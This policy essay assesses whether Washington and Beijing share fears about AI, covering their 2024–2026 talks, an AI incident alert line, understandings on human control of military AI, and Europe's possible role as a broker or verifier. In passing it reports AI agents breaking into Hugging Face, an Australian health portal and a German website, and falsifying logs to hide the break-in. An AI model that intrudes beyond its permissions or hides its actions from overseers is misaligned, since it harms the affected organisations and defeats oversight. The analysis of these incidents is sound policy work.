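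Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a Concordia finding cited in a Jewish World Review column. Regulators have gaps too. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacked regular expert testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. He was talking about compliance with existing rules, which is easier to check than whether a model would resist its developers.

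The most revealing case is GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* put it close to American systems at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai postponed releasing the weights, but did not cancel the release, because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Chinese companies win users abroad largely by giving their models away, so even a delay is a disadvantage.

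Some people also defend open models on safety grounds. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American systems refused to help investigate because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model.

### The case for narrow cooperation

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has made the most detailed Chinese proposal for working with Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals. The two governments could name critical infrastructure that is off limits and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activity. To address malfunctions, they could compare testing methods and agree on emergency contact points, which might grow into a crisis channel.

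Her argument for the contact points does not depend on AI having aims of its own. If an AI system issues a false warning or launches a cyberattack by mistake, the other side may think the attack is deliberate and retaliate before anyone knows what happened. A government that considers runaway superintelligence fanciful could still want a contact point for such incidents. The 1963 hotline met a similar need.

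Xiao criticises Beijing more directly than is usual for a scholar at a leading Chinese state university. She writes that Beijing complains that discussions are politicised but has not publicly set out an agenda or objectives, so Washington shapes most of the programme. She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington did the opposite with its November chip rules.

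Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on an existing US–Chinese understanding that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two sides to agree on red lines and then bring in other nuclear powers. He also lists loss of control over AI agents among the dangers they should assess together. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises these views from May 2026 and also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. She favours cooperation on a similar range of risks, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

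Chinese scholars who publish in English and attend meetings with Americans are a select group, and the government may find their moderation useful. They would also make up an epistemic community like the one that formed around Olof Palme. As with Georgy Arbatov in Moscow, it is hard to judge their influence from their access.

### What the public thinks

In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83 percent agreed, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

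The gap is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from the sample. Ipsos polls online, and it warns that its respondents in countries like China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people have probably gained more from new technology than villagers. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise something the government promotes. The question is also about products and services, so someone who likes a translation app but worries about engineered viruses could truthfully agree with the statement. The answers therefore don't measure how many people in either country fear a catastrophe.

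Xi does not seem to have been under the kind of political pressure that nuclear fallout put on Eisenhower and Macmillan. He faces no elections, and the survey suggests that the Chinese public was not pushing him to slow down AI development. If Chinese leaders are worried about losing control of AI, the concern probably came from experts.

### Belief or diplomacy?

Georgy Malenkov's warning about nuclear war is good evidence of what he believed because it hurt him politically. But Chinese officials take no risk by talking about loss of control, since Xi himself has done so, and their use of the phrase is weak evidence of what they think.

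The framework's intended audience is better evidence of what Beijing fears. Sheehan and Singer argue that it is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The official English translation shows that its sponsors also wanted foreigners to read it. But the framework includes detailed instructions for revoking an agent's credentials, which a government would hardly need if it were only trying to impress Americans.

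Officials and their advisers seem to regard loss of control as possible but not urgent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but gave this medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Mythos the government had put AI safety on the agenda but had not made up its mind about it.

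The evidence has become somewhat stronger since then. In September 2026 Concordia reported that the Chinese AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. So the language reflects some real belief, probably firmer about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about runaway systems. But diplomacy better explains why Xi chose the phrase "always under human control" for Trump. The phrase commits China to nothing specific, presents it as a responsible power and gives the two leaders something to agree on while they quarrel over chips.

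Critics suspect that Beijing's stated concern about AI is insincere. Some, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, expect Beijing to use talks mainly to complain about export controls. An American analyst told Axios in May that China had used the Biden-era talks to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. The analyst said that if China sent technical experts, that would show the new talks were real. This test is reasonable but easy to pass, since Beijing could send good engineers to learn what the Americans know.

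Actions that went against China's commercial interests would be harder to fake. The government could require developers to show, before release, that a model does not deceive its testers or resist shutdown, and could punish a favoured company that failed. It could block the release of a capable model's weights, even though Chinese firms depend on open release to compete abroad. By late October 2026 it had introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia's newsletter said these did not mean the end of open weights. A breakdown in the dialogue with Washington would also be informative, because officials who had adopted the language of AI risk for Americans would have little use for it, while those who believed it would keep funding the tests.

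## Have the fears that overlap been enough to bring Washington and Beijing to talks?

Washington and Beijing both say publicly that they worry about criminals using AI, AI agents acting without permission, and machines making decisions in war. Since 2024 they have reached a few agreements on these dangers, none of them a treaty. The requirements these agreements place on each side are better evidence of fear than the speeches around them.

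### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to begin government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, which Washington had already said it would not negotiate. Each side published its own account of the talks. Officials spoke that summer of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

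The two governments already had some common language about the danger. Two weeks before the California meeting, both had signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. But their delegations in Geneva were poorly matched. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Beijing probably saw the meeting as part of managing relations with Washington. No AI system had yet caused an international incident either, so the conversation could easily turn to chips.

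Biden and Xi did better in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much by saying so. Washington had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, and nobody had shown that Beijing planned to let a machine launch its missiles. The promise also covers only the decision itself, so a computer may still warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, with only minutes left to question it.

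### Mythos, the agents and the Beijing summit

Donald Trump's administration held no official AI dialogue with China in its first year. Five weeks before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Such a model threatens Chinese computers as well as American ones, since both countries use much of the same software. Mythos Preview was also unreleased, so Chinese institutions could not use it to find their own flaws first.

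Scott Bessent said in Beijing that the two countries would draw up an AI safety protocol, and that they could talk because the United States was in the lead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Fudan University (2026) argued that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more guarded and called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

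The timing suggests that Mythos helped, but the leaders had other reasons to meet. They had been easing their trade dispute since meeting in South Korea in October 2025, and both wanted the visit to go well. Mythos may have affected what they added to the agenda more than whether they talked.

Bessent later claimed that Beijing had grown alarmed about its own companies' models as well. "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," he told Axios, according to The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. His account is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, because he was trying to win support for his proposal.

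Two break-ins by AI agents also became public between the Beijing summit and Xi's return visit in September. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They then falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to VOA, which cites Reuters. The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had also breached one of its health data portals. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened in June, during another internal exercise, and that the agent entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

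No officer or spy had ordered either break-in. AI agents that acted without permission and hid it were much closer to loss of control than anything governments could point to in 2024. But the known victims were an American company and the Australian government, and nobody died. China suffered no known damage. Washington and Beijing had already agreed in May to talk, so the break-ins cannot explain that decision, but they did shape what Washington proposed next.

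### An alarm line without a threshold

Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments planned an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), the September agenda would also include intellectual property protection. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent had said the opposite, that China was talking because it was behind. Each side thus attributed the other's interest in talks to a fear of losing the race, and neither mentioned a fear of the technology.

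On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of this discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is nearly all about trade, with a single sentence on AI at the end.

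The next day, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". He then wanted to discuss protocols so that both could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and "non-state actors", meaning criminals and other private groups. Bessent treated a shared fear as something the talks might produce, since he would not have needed to negotiate a list of common dangers if Washington and Beijing had already feared the same thing.

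Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House that week. The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American description of the dialogue's purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing's description of dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), suggests opportunity more than danger.

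Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government explained which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose. Specialists whom VOA interviewed suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent's unauthorised entry to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that involves nuclear command systems.

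The choice of threshold affects which incidents would require a call. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have required one under Triolo's trigger but might not have under Chan's. The Australian break-in would not have met Triolo's trigger, because the portal belonged to a third country.

For a line to work, each government also has to know what its own companies' models have done. Triolo says both governments would first have to require the major developers to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Trump's June order on advanced models only asks for cooperation, so a company could find out about an escaped agent days before the White House did.

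The agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971 is a closer precedent than the 1963 hotline, which carried messages between leaders who already knew they were in a crisis. Under the agreement, each side promised to notify the other at once of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a break-in by an AI agent may look just like one by a human spy, and both countries spy on each other's networks. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without common criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

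A government can use such a line without trusting its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an incident does it 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while retaliation for a supposed attack would do 50. If a call reliably prevents retaliation, calling is the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation is above one in ten. For incidents that the other side is likely to notice, the line could therefore work without inspectors. Governments would keep quiet about incidents they expected to stay hidden, including near misses from which the other side could learn. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

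### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange by November. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and in a speech on 10 November he said that the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). EconoTimes noted on 17 November that China's public summary of the plan did not list model testing or human command, the subjects Bessent expected to cover. Neither government had announced a date by then.

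It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent was in Shenzhen when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, so officials may have talked about AI there. But neither AsiaOne nor VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions a round in its account of the summit's results. By contrast, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces discussed crisis communications on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea and in the air from 18 to 20 November. If the AI round did take place, the governments publicised it much less than their military talks.

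As of early December, Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Trump later told Fox News that Xi was coming, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. Tariffs seemed to be the most pressing business between them, and Washington had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

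### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The evidence that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions is Bessent's interview with CNBC. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements and said it had nothing to do with competition.

Xi's remark about human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, was less specific and could apply to chatbots as well as weapons. Xi may well have said more in the meeting, and Bessent had no obvious reason to invent an agreement that Beijing could deny. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

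The understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima promise, but its terms are weaker. The Lima promise was to keep the nuclear decision under human control, whereas Bessent spoke only of human involvement. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is involved in the decision but does not control it.

Competition also matters more here than Bessent suggested. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. If so, each side would gain by letting its machines decide while the other waited for a human. As in Stein's dilemmas of common interests, a promise to leave decisions to humans would then need checking, and inspectors would find it very hard to establish whether a human had made a particular decision in battle.

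### Agreement about dangers, disagreement about remedies

Before the talks resumed, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, which they compared in the original languages. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, they sorted the contents by the risks and governance measures discussed, using an adapted version of AGORA, an American archive of AI laws and policies. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, consulting many kinds of stakeholders and using AI to improve safety.

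These are mostly concerns about whether ordinary products can be trusted, and two countries could agree on all of them without fearing any catastrophe. The study compares what governments and companies write, and the Chinese use of "controllable" shows how one word can cover different worries. The study also predates Mythos and the break-ins, and the overlap that later appeared in official talks is narrower and more alarming.

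| Subject | Washington | Beijing | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | On Bessent's list of dangers | In the official safety framework | No joint measure announced |
| Agents acting without permission | On Bessent's list of dangers | In the official safety framework | Alarm line agreed, threshold undefined |
| Machines deciding on war | Wants humans involved | Wants AI under human control | Written promise on nuclear use, oral understanding on other operations |
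| Slowing development | Trump refuses | Has not said whether it would | None |
| Chips | Restricts sales to China | Counts the restrictions as a safety risk | Kept out of the September AI talks |
| Access to models | Wants to protect its companies' technology | Wary of foreign inspection | None |

The top three rows list dangers, and the bottom three list mostly measures that would limit a country's power or its companies' business. The two governments agree on what could go wrong, but neither has accepted such a limit to prevent it. They may even hold the same position on slowing down, since neither wants to go first.

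US officials have taken different positions on slowing AI development. Trump has said that a slower pace would help China catch up. Bessent said in September that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to" and that OpenAI's management, not its agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The News presents him as favouring a slowdown of increasingly powerful models, but he was leaving that choice to companies, not offering China a joint limit.

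### Real fear or cheap talk?

Trump's officials dislike international rules on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in The Next Web. The administration still proposed the alarm line itself. Chinese officials accepted it, although many of their analysts suspect that American safety proposals are a trap. Both governments dealt with AI separately from chips, which had dominated China's complaints in Geneva. Xi also talked about AI safety in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The two governments would have had little reason to do this if they thought AI accidents were imaginary, so I think some real worry lies behind the talks.

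However, the steps so far have required almost nothing of either side. No company has had to delay a model because of them, and neither government is publicly known to have given the other any information about its systems. Trump and Xi also needed something to announce while they argued about trade, and the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

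The alarm line is also weak evidence of a shared fear as defined here, because it requires neither side to show restraint. It would help after an agent had escaped or a hospital's systems had failed. A government could want one because it feared mistaken retaliation by the other, without thinking that slower development would make accidents less likely. The Shenzhen understanding does call for restraint, but it is only oral and has no checks.

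Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees comparing how each country views the risks as the most realistic short-term aim, according to VOA. That modest exchange could matter if it changed what either government believed. A domestic law requiring companies to report incidents, so that governments had information to share over a hotline, would be stronger evidence of fear. So would a shared threshold that obliged a government to admit an embarrassing accident.

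### No go-between

The two governments arranged all of this themselves. Since Geneva they have met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and the officials who negotiate tariffs have put AI on the agenda. Switzerland supplied the venue in 2024 but did not propose terms. Britain brought both governments to Bletchley Park and helped them agree on a text shared by 28 countries and the EU, but the bilateral talks that followed stalled after one round.

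No published account of the 2026 agreements mentions a European or other outside government carrying messages or drafting proposals. Secret help is still possible, since Gordievsky's role in 1983 stayed secret for years. But Bessent and He talked directly without difficulty, and neither needed an outsider to make a proposal for him, whereas Kennedy had needed U Thant to do so.

Of the other countries, Russia came closest to joining the talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and signed a joint declaration on strategic stability, international security and energy, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The article does not mention AI. Australia has no part in the dialogue or the incident channel, although an American company's agent had entered its health portal.

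## Is Europe exposed to AI catastrophe as it was to nuclear war, and would either side want it as a broker?

Germany had an incident much like Australia's. Reuters reported on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* links to that report in a list of the summer's breakouts, which also includes models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. The incident had no obvious connection to Germany's location, whereas Germans would have been among the first to die in a Soviet–American war because the two armies faced each other on their territory.

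### A danger without a battlefield

A pathogen made with AI's help would spread along travel routes from wherever someone released it. The first known cases of Covid-19 were in the Chinese city of Wuhan, but by mid-March 2020 the World Health Organization was calling Europe the centre of the pandemic. Cyberattacks spread through shared software. In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine by hiding a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and also damaged Russian companies.

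An AI system that escaped its makers could in principle copy itself to any data centre with suitable chips. *AI Preparedness*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5 percent. That small share makes Europe a less likely place for such a system to start or hide, but gives it little protection against what the system might do.

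The European Union has about 450 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. If a pandemic killed the same proportion of people everywhere, roughly 5 to 6 percent of the dead would be in the EU, about 4 percent in the United States and about 17 percent in China. By contrast, in the limited nuclear war that Arkin, von Hippel and Levi imagined in 1982, about 10 million Germans would have died without a bomb falling on either superpower. A real pandemic would not kill evenly. Europe's older population would raise its share of the deaths from a disease like Covid-19, and its hospitals would lower it, but neither would concentrate the deaths in Europe as that nuclear war would have.

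CFG itself says that Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India share "deep exposure to frontier AI, without direct control over its development". If exposure qualifies a country to mediate, it qualifies India as much as France.

In one respect, AI suits a European broker better than nuclear weapons did. Europeans could fear a nuclear war confined to Europe, which Washington and Moscow had less reason to fear. It is hard to imagine a pandemic or a runaway AI system that spared the United States and China, so Europe's interests should be closer to theirs on these dangers. But because the two powers are as exposed as Europe, they also have less need for a European to explain the danger to them.

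European leaders have not shown much alarm either. According to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*, a Romanian report based on Politico, EU leaders first discussed AI at a summit in Dublin, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told them he saw a 10 to 20 percent risk that it would eventually wipe out humanity. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had said on arrival that there were much more important things, meaning the choice of an EU representative for peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The leaders soon moved on to that. This was understandable with a war on the EU's border, and a single summit is thin evidence. Still, Harold Macmillan worked for years on a nuclear test ban before his treaty, and no European leader has yet made AI a cause in the same way.

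### Losing access

A foreign government can take away the AI systems that European companies use, a risk that Americans mostly escape. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

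Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. The company, which had a commercial interest in playing this down, called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change. Washington also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

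The suspension lasted 18 days and probably did little lasting damage. It still resembles what Europeans feared in 1981 more than any pandemic would, because a superpower made a decision that harmed them but, on paper, spared its own citizens. In practice Americans lost the models too, and the stakes were far smaller than in 1981. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, cautioned against nuclear comparisons in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He argued that AI is so widely used across the economy that a cut-off during a diplomatic quarrel would hurt ordinary businesses as well as defence.

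European officials reacted to the American controls as customers and allies. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible threats over trade.

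Either remedy would take years, and in the meantime a dependent user has good reason to stay close to its supplier. AI Directory, citing the Financial Times, reported that American and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" plan around the G7 summit in June, which would give close allies access to the newest models. Late that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs, although France had at first opposed joining. Pax Silica was not a response to the suspension, but both draw Europe closer to Washington. Snyder's work on alliances would predict this, since an ally that fears abandonment moves closer to its protector. A government that moves closer to Washington also looks less impartial to Beijing.

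### Bletchley and Paris

Europeans have achieved more as hosts. The British government invited China to its November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, although some members of the governing party objected. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and promised joint study of the dangers and further meetings. In Zartman and Touval's terms, Britain acted as a formulator by supplying wording that both rivals could accept. Its alliance with the United States did not keep China away.

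The declaration did not commit anyone to limits, however. On the second day a smaller group of governments, mostly American allies, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. So Britain could get both powers to describe the danger together, but China was not part of the first practical work.

France and India chaired the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed its declaration, which called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI but covered access and sustainability much more than disaster. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance attacked regulation at the summit, as described earlier.

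Joe Biden was president during the Bletchley summit and Donald Trump during the Paris one, and that alone could explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The two summits therefore don't establish that the United States and China can agree on a text only if it is about catastrophe. France and Britain, Europe's two most active hosts, also disagreed in Paris, where France promoted the declaration and Britain would not sign it.

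### The EU as a regulator

The EU has legal powers over leading developers that no other outside party can match. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

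Paul Triolo thinks the alarm line between Washington and Beijing depends on compulsory reporting by developers. European law already requires such reporting from American companies that sell in Europe, while Trump's June order does not. In principle, the Commission could learn of an escaped agent at about the same time as the White House. But it could hardly tell Beijing, because the AI Act obliges it to protect companies' secrets, Washington would treat disclosure as a betrayal, and companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Europe. The law also has less force over unreleased models, and several of the break-ins in 2026 happened during internal exercises.

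Companies have voluntarily accepted some of this. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others signed a code of practice on how to comply, and CFG wants the EU to promote the code's safety section as a worldwide minimum. Meta refused to sign, and CFG's list of signatories includes no Chinese company. CFG also proposes that the EU begin with regulatory talks with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. A standard accepted mainly by American companies could help Europe learn about their models, but it doesn't give Europe comparable information about Chinese ones.

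Britain's standing comes instead from technical experience. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reports that European and British officials had worked for years on questions the Trump administration was only now facing. Continental Europe has less expertise, and CFG complains that the EU's AI Office has a limited mandate, independence and budget. The EU has most of the legal authority, but most of the technical experience is in Britain, which left the EU in 2020.

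### Inspectors for hire

CFG makes the most direct case for a European broker. It argues that neither Washington nor Beijing could credibly check the other's compliance with an AI agreement, because each would suspect any arrangement the other ran. It says Europe could develop the tools for checking compliance and run them as a trusted third party, a role it compares to Vienna's in the Cold War.

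It proposes three kinds of tools:

- Features built into chips would show where a chip is and what kind of task it is running, so that an inspector could tell whether a country was training a large model where it had promised not to.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties work out a joint answer without showing each other their data. An inspector might learn whether a model passes a dangerous-capability test without seeing the model, while its developer would not see the test questions.
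- Tamper-evident logs link each record to the one before it by a cryptographic code, so that nobody can quietly alter an old entry.

The second would help most with Beijing's main worry, that inspection is a cover for spying. Khrushchev rejected inspectors because they would see more than they came to check. A method that reveals only the answer would meet that objection if it worked on models of this size. The logs can prove that a record has not changed since it was made, but not that it was true, or that no second data centre was running without logs.

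To accept the chip features, Beijing would have to trust the chips as well as the Europeans who read their signals. American companies design most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it. CFG admits that the technology needs sustained research before anyone can use it, that both powers would have to agree, and that Europe might seem to be taking sides.

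Its argument that rivals need an outsider to inspect each other is also overstated. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases under the 1987 treaty abolishing their ground-launched medium-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which CFG cites as an example of European credibility, mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, and did not verify the superpowers' own cuts. The comparison with Vienna has a weakness too, because the neutral hosts there rarely proposed terms or checked anything.

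CFG tested its recommendations against five imagined futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI improves itself. In the "Diplomacy" scenario, a serious accident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate, and Europe's experience becomes valuable. Europe's role as a broker in this scenario therefore depends on a fear it did not create. Because verification takes so long to develop, CFG argues that Europe should start before anyone asks for it. That is a good reason to fund the research even if nobody ever invites Europe to mediate.

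### Other plans for Europe

Two other think tanks have examined Europe's choices, and neither recommends brokering. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), in Brussels, classifies governments by how much control the state has over AI and how concentrated private power is. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds American policy moving closer to the Chinese model, in which companies serve the state's aims. It favours an alliance with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore over an attempt to build a European "digital empire", and it recommends moderate regulation and more competition among companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, would gain from lighter regulation but probably not from tougher competition policy.

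Brookings, an American think tank, likewise wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their resources so that dependence on the United States or China does not become "subordination". It thinks their best opportunity is AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the equipment. Its aims are modest because the gap in spending is so large. Five American companies may spend more than 700 billion dollars in 2026, much of it on AI, while the EU has offered up to 10 billion euros of public money for as many as seven large computing centres and hopes to attract 20 billion from investors.

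Both plans would make Europe more independent, which might one day make it a better broker. But a group of middle powers with its own rules and markets would be a third competitor, with interests to defend against both rivals. Brookings criticizes Europe's current position on the grounds that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management."

### How much do the objections weigh?

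Europe's lack of leading AI developers hardly matters for carrying messages between the two sides, but it does matter for checking AI models. Digi24's *Europa, absentă din marea dezbatere privind siguranța IA*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, attributes Europe's absence from the safety debate of September 2026 mainly to its having no company like Anthropic or Nvidia. Carrying messages takes discretion and access to both leaders, and U Thant carried proposals in 1962 although his country, Burma, had no nuclear weapons. Checking a model for dangerous abilities takes people who know how such models work, and CFG concedes that Europe cannot credibly mediate or assess risks without them.

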